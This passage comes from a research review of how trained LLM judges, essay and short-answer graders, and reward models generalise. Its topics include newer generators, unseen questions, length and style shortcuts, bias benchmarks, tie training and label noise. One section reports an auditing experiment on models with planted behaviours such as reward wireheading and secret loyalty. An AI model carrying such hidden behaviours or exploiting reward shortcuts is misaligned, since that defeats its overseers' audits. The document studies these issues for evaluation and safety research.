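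Some of the individual gaps could be due to chance. Each test set has about 2,500 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about one point, and a gap between two test sets must be nearly three points to be distinguishable from chance on its own. The FutureProof gaps on MMLU-Pro are all smaller than that. The gaps have the same sign across judges, which is some evidence that they are real, but it is weaker than it seems because the judges were tested on the same pairs.

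### Are stronger models' mistakes just harder to spot?

Strong answers may be harder for any judge to assess, trained or not. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, studied this with prompted judges. Fifteen models attempted problems with known answers, and the same fifteen then judged single solutions as correct or incorrect.

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers a judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Sensitivity was mostly high and rose slightly as the models generating the answers got stronger, but specificity fell sharply. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

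Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes generators make. A weak generator often contradicts itself or makes some other error that is visible on the surface. A strong one may miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution reads well. When they had a separate model look for surface errors, it found fewer in stronger generators' solutions.

The untrained base models in the shelf-life experiments show the same effect. On DeepScaleR they scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones. Their average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. These averages are so close that we cannot conclude from FutureProof that training caused the drop, even though the untrained models are an imperfect control. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only a few points above the 25% expected from random guessing.

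RefreshAdvantage controls for difficulty because it compares two judges on the same pairs. By itself, it can't rule out that strong answers are better training material for any purpose. If that were the only reason for the advantage, judges trained on strong answers would gain just as much on weak answers. But the advantage was larger on strong answers in all nine DeepScaleR comparisons, by 5.2 points on average.

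CompatibilityShift supports the same conclusion. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones, while every untrained model scored higher on weak answers.

A little algebra shows how far this evidence goes. Let $d$ be the extra difficulty of strong answers, $m_w$ the cost to a weak-trained judge of meeting strong answers, and $m_s$ the cost to a strong-trained judge of meeting weak ones. If these effects simply add up, then

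$$\text{FutureProof} = -(d + m_w), \qquad \text{CompatibilityShift} = d - m_s$$

and adding the two removes $d$:

$$m_w + m_s = -(\text{FutureProof} + \text{CompatibilityShift}) \approx 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2$$

So unfamiliar answers do hurt trained judges' performance, regardless of difficulty. How the 5.2 points split between the two directions depends on $d$, which nobody measured directly. If $d$ is 3.5, as the untrained models' results suggest, unfamiliarity caused almost none of the drop for judges trained on weak answers; if $d$ is zero, it caused all of it. Singh and colleagues conclude that moving from weak to strong answers is the harder shift, but their figures fit the opposite conclusion about equally well. Either way, there is still a case for retraining on current answers, because RefreshAdvantage is positive whatever the cause.

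All the generators date from early 2025 or earlier. Models have improved a great deal since, so a judge trained in 2024 and still in use probably faces a larger shift than any in these experiments.

### Questions the judge has not seen

The evidence on new questions is clearer. On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 trained judges did worse on unseen questions than on seen ones, as did all 12 on MMLU-Pro. The untrained base models scored nearly the same on both DeepScaleR sets (an average difference of 0.3 points), so the drop on DeepScaleR came from training, not from harder questions.

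The most accurate judges had the largest gaps between seen and unseen questions. The 24-billion-parameter judge trained on strong answers with the combined recipe scored 81.3% on seen questions and 71.1% on unseen ones. Judges trained with SFT alone had smaller gaps, but they were also less accurate on seen questions.

One plausible reason is that the judge remembers answers from training. Each of these questions has a single correct answer, and the training examples include GPT-4o's explanations of why one response is right. A judge that remembers the answer only has to check which response reaches it. If so, 71% is closer to the judge's real skill than 81%. Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation, but whatever the cause, a test that reuses training questions, even with new responses, overstates how well the judge will do on new questions.

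Their unseen questions still came from the same collection as the training questions. In use, new questions may also be harder or cover a different subject. Zhou and colleagues found that harder problems lower sensitivity, because prompted judges tend to work out their own solution and compare the answer with it. When their solution is wrong, they reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A trained judge that reasons before giving a verdict could fail in the same way, and its training would not be the cause.

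### Continuing to train an old judge

A developer can train the existing judge further on new answers instead of starting again for each generation of models. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on DeepScaleR, giving each judge trained on weak answers one more pass through the strong ones. The table gives accuracy on unseen questions before and after this extra training.

| Consistent accuracy (%) | Weak answers | Strong answers | Strong answers, judge trained only on strong ones |
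|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 → 40.1 | 33.9 → 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.4 → 55.3 | 54.9 → 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 68.6 → 66.8 | 65.4 → 66.1 | 69.7 |

The gap between performance on weak and strong answers narrowed for all three judges, but that is an improvement only if the lower score rises. It clearly rose for Llama. Ministral's gap closed because the judge got worse on weak answers, which also explains most of the narrowing for the largest judge.

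The paper also reports that the benefit of training a new judge from scratch nearly disappears for the two Mistral-made models, but in its appendix the new judges are still ahead by 4.3 and 3.7 points. The continued judges had about 1,000 training steps on strong answers, compared with 2,800 for the new ones, so they might have done better with a longer run.

### Graders of student work

Schools and universities face both shifts whenever they set a new exam. Their graders usually score one answer at a time, and teachers supply the labels. Researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

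$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{g,h} (g-h)^2\, O_{gh}}{\sum_{g,h} (g-h)^2\, E_{gh}}$$

$O_{gh}$ counts how often the model gave grade $g$ when the teacher gave $h$, and $E_{gh}$ is the count expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Squaring the difference between grades makes a two-grade error count four times as much as a one-grade error.

Many published scores come from tests on the same questions used in training, so they don't measure how well a judge handles new ones. For example, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) discusses an earlier project in which models fine-tuned on 3,192 essays reached a QWK of 0.81 on test essays that answered the same eight writing prompts. *Activations as Features* (2025) reports that essay-scoring models often fail to generalise from one prompt to another,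 but that a simple linear formula fitted to a language model's internal values scored essays on new prompts well. This suggests that the model already contains the information needed to judge essays on new prompts, and that the usual ways of training a scorer sometimes fail to use it.

Short factual answers are a harder test. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 3,770 graded answers from a university data-mining course. The models' QWK was on average 0.25 lower on the test data than on the validation data, though both came from the same course. The test data had 177 new answers to familiar questions and 84 answers to new questions, so new questions can explain only part of the drop.

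Fine-tuning still helped on that test. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.603 with five worked examples in its prompt to 0.677 after training, although the trained version gave grades that were 1.87 points too high on average. Every test question was new on SciEntsBank, a set of science answers by schoolchildren. Raikote and colleagues got a QWK of only 0.436 from a trained grader on that set, even after leaving out the 30% of answers on which the grader was least confident.

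They also continued training the model, using simulated teacher corrections for the low-confidence answers and mixing older examples on similar questions into each update. Without the older examples, QWK fell to 0.025 because the model forgot what it had learned before. Ministral's decline on weak answers may be a mild case of the same forgetting.

How much a new question differs from the training questions seems to matter a lot. *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on answers to related questions. The fine-tuned model graded short answers better than a prompted GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o had a reference answer.

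Trained graders can also cope with new criteria. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) tested essay graders on scoring guides they hadn't been trained on. The best fine-tuned Llama model scored 2.1% higher than a prompted GPT-5-mini on macro F1 (an F1 score averaged over the grades) and 1.9% lower than GPT-5. Training on labels for general essay traits, independent of any one guide, helped most when the grader had no scored essays from the new task. Adding such essays improved results further.

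Prompted graders also have trouble with unfamiliar material. In *S-GRADES*, Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026) combined 14 grading datasets, gave three general models five worked examples from one dataset, and tested them on another. When the examples came from a different essay collection, GPT-4o mini's QWK fell by 5.3%, Llama 4 Scout's fell by 96.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 9.4%. Essay examples made all three models 13% to 76% worse at grading short answers. As with GPT-4 on PandaLM's test, the examples lowered scores without any fine-tuning.

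New answers may also be harder to grade for every model, just as strong generators' mistakes are. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, separated the two explanations statistically. They prompted 17 open models to grade the same student answers and fitted

$$P(\text{grader } i \text{ is right on answer } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j + u_{i,t(j)})$$

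where $\theta_i$ is the grader's ability, $b_j$ is the answer's difficulty, $u$ is how well that grader does on that particular question, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability.

Gemma-3-12B correctly graded 16.6% of the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank answers, and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. These scores are low partly because an answer counts as hard when these models get it wrong. But difficulty estimates from one half of the models correlated at 0.79 with estimates from the other half, so difficulty depends largely on the answers themselves. Hard answers tended to be further in meaning from the reference answer and less like other students' answers. A similar analysis of trained judges could measure $d$, which the shelf-life experiments leave undetermined.

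### A misalignment scorer in safety audits

What a judge has to recognise can also change. In a small 2026 experiment on auditing AI models, a researcher trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to score transcripts for signs of misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that a model's developers did not intend. The last round of training used 413 examples from models with four planted behaviours, scored by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On held-out examples of this kind, the Gemma model's scores correlated with Sonnet's at 0.48.

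The researcher then offered the scorer as a tool to auditing agents in AuditBench, where an agent questions a model and tries to identify its planted behaviour. In an early run, the scorer seemed to raise the success rate from 48% to 60%, but the overall gain disappeared in a larger run with 25 audits per behaviour. It clearly helped with one of the seven behaviours, reward wireheading, which was in its training data and which agents rarely identified without help.

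It clearly hurt with another behaviour, secret loyalty. That behaviour was also in the training data, but the agents were already identifying it, and the scores apparently led them away from a correct line of inquiry. For two behaviours outside the training data, the changes were +4 and −16 points, neither distinguishable from chance.

The result fits the idea that a small judge recognises only what it trained on, but the evidence is weak. Each condition had 25 audits and about a third succeeded, so the standard error of a difference is around 13 points, and one clear gain in seven comparisons could be luck. The audit results also depend as much on how agents used the scorer as on how accurate it was. In the early runs, 98% of the calls that agents chose to make checked a response they had just elicited to test their own hypothesis.

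## Shortcuts in the training data

A judge that does badly on new questions or new models may have learned a shortcut, which is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label should measure. The standard example is length. If the longer answer usually wins in the training pairs, a judge can do well by picking the longer answer, and it will keep doing so when that answer is no better.

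Training can teach a judge a shortcut. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) fine-tuned judges that scored almost 100% on held-out tasks but lost up to 99 points after a change that did not affect the correct answer. It is less clear that training explains judges' well-known preference for long or polished answers, because many models not trained as judges share it.

Some surface features are legitimate cues. If the instruction sets a limit of 100 words, length is part of what the label measures. Shortcuts also differ from label noise, or wrong labels. A dataset can contain a shortcut even if every label is right, because the longer answers may have been better. Wrong labels can also create a shortcut if the errors all favor the same feature, for instance when a teacher model scores long answers too highly.

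### When length predicts the label

If the longer answer is better in 80% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer scores 80% on an in-domain test set. On a target task where the longer answer is better in 30% of pairs, the same judge scores 30%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Training can produce such a judge even if it is able to see quality. Say its reading of quality is right 75% of the time, independently of length. The best way to combine two independent clues is to add their log odds:

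$$\text{length: } \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.39 \qquad\qquad \text{quality: } \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.10$$

Length has the larger weight, so it determines the verdict whenever the clues disagree, and the judge's verdicts match those of the length rule. A judge that relied on quality alone would score 75% on both tests, which is 5 points worse in-domain and 45 points better on the target task. However, the training data give no reason to prefer that judge.

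More data of the same kind doesn't help, since another million pairs would only confirm the 80%. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this for DPO. For each training pair, let $c$ be the difference between winner and loser in a feature that matters, and $s$ the difference in one that doesn't. With one feature of each kind, their solution gives the irrelevant feature the weight

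$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{E[c^2]\,E[s] - E[cs]\,E[c]}{E[c^2]\,E[s^2] - E[cs]^2}$$

where $E$ is an average over the training distribution and $\beta$ is a training constant. The weight can differ from zero because winners have more of the feature on average ($E[s] \neq 0$), or because the feature tends to come with real quality ($E[cs] \neq 0$). The number of pairs does not appear at all.

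The proof assumes a simple linear model and small score differences. It should also apply to a judge that scores each answer and learns from pairs, because that judge minimises the same kind of loss.

Real preference data lean less heavily towards longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer won 56–63% of the time across open datasets. Despite this mild imbalance, the trained models' scores were strongly linked to length. Close pairs may be part of the reason, since even a weak clue can decide the verdict when two answers are otherwise hard to tell apart.

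### The ALFAgent experiment

Xu and Gao studied judges that read the log of a failed run by an AI agent (a model that works through a task in steps) and name the step that caused the failure. Finding that step should require comparing it with others. In one run, for example, the agent decides it has "accounted for" a book it is looking for, although the previous step shows the drawer is empty.

The runs came from Who&When Pro, a benchmark that causes errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In runs by ALFAgent, which plays a text game, the steps after the inserted error contain no written reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%), without using what any step says.

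The researchers fine-tuned two open models on the labels, each with two random seeds, and tested the four resulting judges only on tasks that were not in their training data. All four scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above a prompted GPT-4.1.

Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then filled in the missing reasoning by writing one sentence for each step that gave a purpose for the agent's action. The faulty step did not change, but the reasoning now continued to the end of the log.

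| Accuracy (%) | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained (two seeds) | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained (two seeds) | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | 48.2 |

The trained judges lost 31 to 99 points, while these prompted judges lost at most 9. A further check suggests that the drop comes from where the reasoning stops, not from the added words. When Xu and Gao appended one generic sentence to every step after the error, the trained judges lost 1 to 59 points. The two judges also tested with the same sentence before the error lost no points in that test.

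The larger trained judge still beat every prompted one after the change, so its training was not purely harmful. But it may not have learned to compare steps, because the ALFAgent runs contain another cue it could have used.

### Three tests for a shortcut

The other cue is in the wording of the faulty step. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that sees one step at a time, so it cannot compare steps. It still found the faulty step in all 311 runs. It also found 95.2% of the errors in runs by another agent system, smolagents, where the reasoning almost always continues to the end. The mistake may be plain enough in the text for a careful reader to notice, or inserting the error may have left traces in the wording. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the traces would be a shortcut.

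A test with restricted input shows that a cue exists, but not that a judge uses it. In 53 runs, the agent openly says in the faulty step that it is repeating itself or has nothing to repeat. GPT-4.1 found the error in only 8 of these runs, compared with 175 of the other 257.

To find out whether a judge uses a cue, the researchers move the cue and leave the error in place. Let $f(X)$ be the judge's answer on run $X$, $c(X)$ the step the cue points to, and $\tau$ the change that moves the cue. Among runs where the judge originally chose the cued step and the cue then moved, the follow rate is

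$$\mathcal{F} = \Pr\big[f(\tau(X)) = c(\tau(X))\big]$$

In the ALFAgent test, the cue moved to step 30, the last step. Each trained judge followed it there in at most 8.4% of cases, so the follow rate alone would have suggested that the judges didn't depend on the cue. But a judge can depend on a cue without following it, if moving the cue makes its correct answers wrong but doesn't shift them to the cue's new position. When the trained judges' correct answers became wrong, the new answers were always steps after the error, and the smaller model most often chose step 29. The judges had evidently learned something less simple than "pick the last step with reasoning".

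For this reason, Xu and Gao also measure how much accuracy the trained judges lose, and compare it with the loss for a one-step classifier that cannot see the cue. The classifier lost 9 points on the same runs, so the added text alone explains at most about 9 points of the judges' losses.

The remaining test is to measure a judge's accuracy on the runs where the cue fails. This reveals little about ALFAgent, because the rule fails on only one run there, but it is more useful when a cue is weaker. In 168 runs of a video agent, always guessing the final step misses 45 errors. GPT-4.1 found 27 of those (60%) but missed 39 errors that the guess found, so its overall accuracy was 7 points lower.

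All the evidence on trained judges comes from one agent system, one way of inserting errors and two model sizes. It is still the clearest demonstration of the problem, because the researchers knew what the shortcut was and could move it. Shortcuts such as length or polish are harder to separate from quality.

### Polished wrong answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can distinguish following the instruction from looking good. Each pair has one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't, and in the adversarial sets the wrong answer tends to look better. In the Neighbor set, a weaker model answered the instruction, while a stronger model wrote a fluent answer to a similar but different one.

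Huang and colleagues ran the four judges of 2023 on it, with a small DeBERTa classifier of their own for comparison.

| Accuracy (%) | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | DeBERTa classifier | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 93.5 |
| Adversarial: Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial: GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 42.4 | 76.6 |
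| Adversarial: GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial: Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 75.0 |

The early judges scored 17% to 47% on the adversarial sets, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. These results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the judges' good in-domain scores may rest on surface features.

They also fit the idea that the judges had this weakness before they were trained to judge. Zeng and colleagues found that prompted judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon also scored below chance on the adversarial pairs, and LLaMA-2-Chat is the base model of both Auto-J and Prometheus. Huang and colleagues suspect that the cause predates training on the judge data. A model that has learned to write fluent, wordy text may also favor such text when judging. That would explain why DeBERTa, which doesn't write text, did better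 than all four judges on every adversarial set. But GPT-4 learned to write the same way and does far better still, so that can't be the whole explanation.

### JudgeBiasBench

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on twelve biases, including preferences for length, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery and citations. One of their examples cites an invented "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" to support the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

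They started from pairs that people had ranked. For biases of style, a model rewrote both answers so that the worse one had the tempting feature and the better one lacked it, and a stronger model checked that the better answer was still better. To keep bias apart from plain inability, they counted only judgements that were right before the change:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{judgements right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{judgements right before the change}}$$

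The flip rate still includes some random changes in verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to right. The net loss of accuracy, in the last column below, removes most of this randomness.

| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Flip rate (%) | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 83.9 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 71.8 | 26.9 | 10.4 |
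| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 71.2 | 31.6 | 14.3 |
| Selene 1 Mini, 8B (trained) | 75.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| JudgeLM-7B (trained) | 53.4 | 31.6 | 10.7 |
| Auto-J-13B (trained) | 65.6 | 38.5 | 21.0 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B (trained) | 66.1 | 42.4 | 20.0 |

Zhou, Huang and colleagues conclude that general models resist bias better than fine-tuned judges, and that current fine-tuning may encourage reliance on surface features. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because most of the trained judges have old base models. Comparing Selene with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, is fairer. Selene's flip rate is lower than Llama's, but the two lose almost exactly the same accuracy, so judge training seems to have made Selene more accurate without changing its overall bias.

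Reward models are judges that output only a number, and their ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to their bias. Two of them, both built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 83.1% and 83.0% on the original pairs, but their flip rates were 23.3% and 11.4%. The model with the lower flip rate comes from Skywork's second series, which Skywork trained on 26 million selected pairs.

### Training against the biases

The same team then tried to remove these biases through training. They had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that were plausible, each with a subtle error and one of the tempting features. They added these to ordinary preference pairs and trained a Qwen2.5-7B judge on the combined data, using a little SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

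| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Original pairs (%) | Altered pairs (%) | Flip rate (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 |
| Trained on ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 |
| Trained with the extra wrong answers | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 |

Ordinary judge training made this model less biased, which counts against the idea that training always adds shortcuts. The extra answers then halved the flip rate but lowered the model's JudgeBench score by about 4 points. SFT alone barely changed the flip rate (26.4%), so nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

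The judge trained with the extra answers scored 5 points higher on the altered pairs than on the originals, which is suspicious because the alteration was supposed to make them harder. The added stylistic flourishes always appeared in wrong answers, both in its training data and in the test, so the judge may have learned to penalize flourishes, the reverse of the old shortcut of favoring them. Its results on other benchmarks stayed reasonable, so any such overcorrection is probably limited. A test in which the better answer has the flourish would show whether the judge is overcorrecting.

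Overcorrection does happen elsewhere. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a right answer that was either short or long. An older model favoured the long version. The makers of several newer models had selected training data to remove that preference, but these models penalised length instead, so a short wrong answer could beat a long right one.

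Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed the weights of existing training pairs instead of adding new ones. For each pair, they estimated how counting it more heavily would affect a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. The original model got 87.6% of pairs right when style favoured the right answer and 42.4% when it favoured the wrong one. After retraining with the new weights, it got 73.6% and 56.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (66.9% to 66.4%), so the model relied less on style but was no better at judging. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check because they had tuned the weights to RM-Bench.

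### Learning from ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from their theory. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in some irrelevant feature, such as length. They add ties to the training data and pick the winner of each at random. If $m$ is the difference between the scores a model gives the two answers, its average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\big]$$

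where $\sigma$ turns a score difference into a probability. This is lowest at $m = 0$, so the model does best by ignoring whatever separates the two answers. Ties exert no pressure on the features that matter, because the two answers don't differ in those.

In the length example, adding one tie for every ordinary pair lowers the best weight on length from 1.39 to 0.53, while the weight on quality only falls from 1.10 to 1.00. The judge now follows quality when length and quality favor different answers, so it scores 75% on both tests instead of 80% on the first and 30% on the second.

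According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the same team, near-ties work almost as well as exact ties, and the effect grows with the share of ties. Training still needs some ordinary pairs, because ties carry no information about what makes an answer good. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer ties are enough if they are well chosen. One way to choose them that takes little compute is to pick the ties on which the current model's scores differ most, because the model learns nothing from a tie it already scores equally.

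Cancelling the average difference in style between winning and losing answers is not an equivalent fix, because a model can still pick up style through its correlation with facts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses this method and acknowledges the limitation in its appendix.

The main test on a language model, described in the LessWrong copy of the post, was small. The team trained Llama-3.2-1B to choose between two hotels, using data in which good ratings were correlated with irrelevant details such as street numbers. They then tested it on data where that correlation was absent or reversed. Ties reduced the model's reliance on the irrelevant details without lowering its accuracy on data like the training set. Choosing a hotel resembles pairwise judging, but it is much simpler than grading an essay. Ties also need someone to recognise that two answers are equally good. In the comments, a co-author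 agrees that if labellers can only tell which answers look good, ties cannot teach a model to judge more than that.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Surface features are correlated with one another, so a fix for one can leave the others to do its work. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this by training Llama-3.2-3B with a Skywork reward model as the judge. They subtracted a penalty for length from the judge's score:

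$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy moved from where it had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

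A likely explanation is that reward models already score hedged answers lower, and a length penalty further encourages the trained model to sound sure because hedging takes extra words. In the experiments by Fein and colleagues, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer included an expression of doubt.

A judge that favours short answers might also favour flattering ones. Lamparth and colleagues looked at eight models' replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

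Standard tests can miss a model's bias towards longer or shorter answers. When Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, the average correlation between length and score across all answers fell in magnitude from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one.

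The researchers also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a real fix from a substitution, because the difference may appear only in the answers a model produces after it is optimised against the corrected judge. They recommend using the corrected judge to pick the best of several fresh answers, or briefly training a model on its scores, and then measuring the length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers as well as their correctness. They surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases, and none reports enough to rule out substitution.

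## Where the labels come from and what errors they carry

A judge can also underperform because of problems with its labels. Some errors are random, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. Others are systematic, as when a teacher model marks down every answer that expresses uncertainty. Labels can also be accurate but measure a different quality from the one the judge is meant to assess, as when a developer trains a safety judge on helpfulness ratings.

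Random label errors mostly make a judge look worse than it is, but systematic errors do more damage because the judge learns them and is then rewarded for repeating them on a test with the same errors. Researchers have found many faulty labels, but few experiments show directly that a trained judge learned its errors from them.

### What random and systematic errors do

Suppose each label in a pairwise test is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the pair. A judge with true accuracy $a$ agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

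$$\text{measured agreement} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If $e$ is 0.2, a perfect judge scores 80%, and a judge that is right 75% of the time scores 65%. The true gap of 25 points between them shrinks to 15.

Random errors matter less in training. Among any large group of similar pairs, 80% of the labels still favour the better answer, so a judge with enough data can learn the right verdict. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this on reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were replaced by arbitrary ones, and to 53.2%, about chance, when all the labels were arbitrary.

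Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose the better answer admits uncertainty in 30% of pairs, and the teacher wrongly picks the confident answer in 70% of those but labels all the other pairs correctly. About as many labels are wrong as before (21%), but now the best way to predict the teacher's labels is to pick the confident answer every time.

| Judge | Agreement with the teacher's labels | Verdicts that are right |
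|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 79% | 100% |
| Judge that always picks the confident answer in those pairs | 91% | 70% |

A consistent error does little harm if it doesn't change the order of the answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in the labels, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, presumably because the shift preserved most of the preferences. The teacher's error in the example is different because it reverses the verdict for one kind of answer.

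In real data, the error rate also varies from pair to pair. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts a pair where one answer breaks an explicit instruction, so raters can easily mark it down, with a pair where one answer offers practical help, the other offers empathy, and both are reasonable. The single error rate $e$ therefore averages over easy pairs with few errors and close pairs with many.

The average label error rate is uncertain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are wrong in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 39.0% in HH-RLHF, a large collection of human preferences. *RLTHF* (2025) used a reward model to flag 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF as suspect. Training on data with those labels reversed produced better models than training on the original data, so the reversals probably corrected more labels than they made wrong. However,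 the experiment trained models to answer questions rather than to judge answers.

### When the teacher also labels the test

GPT-4 labelled the in-domain tests for two of the four 2023 judges, JudgeLM and Prometheus, and people labelled those for the other two, PandaLM and Auto-J. Huang and colleagues found that only Prometheus beat prompted GPT-4 on its own in-domain test, one of the two that GPT-4 had labelled. Prometheus's scores correlated with the labels at 0.864, compared with 0.742 for a later version of GPT-4. On the human-labelled tests, GPT-4 led PandaLM by 7 points and Auto-J by 3.

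The Prometheus result cannot show that Prometheus grades better than GPT-4, because it measures only how well each model predicts an earlier GPT-4's scores. But it doesn't prove that Prometheus copied the teacher's mistakes either, since a student can beat its teacher on such a test just by being less erratic. If each label is a stable score plus random noise, and $r$ is the share of the variance that comes from the stable part, then

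$$\text{corr}(\text{teacher's second attempt}, \text{labels}) = r, \qquad \text{corr}(\text{stable score}, \text{labels}) = \sqrt{r}$$

With $r = 0.742$, a judge that had learned the stable score would reach $\sqrt{0.742} = 0.861$, almost exactly Prometheus's figure.

Noise can't be the main explanation, though, because the later GPT-4 agrees less with the judges that Huang and colleagues retrained on these labels than with the labels themselves. So the judges probably learned something from the labels that the later GPT-4's scores don't reflect. It could be the older version's scoring preferences, or it could come from how the data were made. GPT-4 wrote each answer to earn a particular score, so a judge may do well by recognising how GPT-4 writes an answer meant to score 3.

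A judge trained on a teacher model's labels can still learn things that people agree with. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) built its training data from records like JudgeLM's. Its 8-billion-parameter judge scored 78.8% on JudgeLM's test, up from 73.8% for its base model, and 76.8% on PandaLM's human-labelled test, up from 69.6%. A judge that had mainly learned GPT-4's quirks should have gained more on JudgeLM's test. *FairJudge* also added rubrics, reasoning and training against several biases, so not all of the gain can be credited to the original labels.

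### ChartJudge-2B

A developer can avoid rewarding the teacher's habits by having different models label the test data. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) did this with ChartJudge-2B, a 2-billion-parameter judge of answers about charts. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled its 9,725 training examples, while GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, a large trained judge, labelled the test data. In the table, pointwise error is the average distance from the reference score on a scale of 1 to 5, so lower is better.

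| Test data | Pairwise accuracy (%), base → trained | Pointwise error, base → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about charts | 54.0 → 61.7 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| Captions on a chart's structure | 27.2 → 64.6 | 2.1 → 1.6 |
| Captions on a chart's main findings | 3.0 → 52.3 | 0.9 → 1.3 |

Training improved pairwise judging on all three sets but made pointwise scoring worse on two. Laskar and colleagues suggest that Gemini uses the scale differently from the models that labelled the test. This is plausible, because two graders can agree on which answer is better even if one scores every answer a point lower. ChartJudge's scores also had a positive rank correlation with those of larger models.

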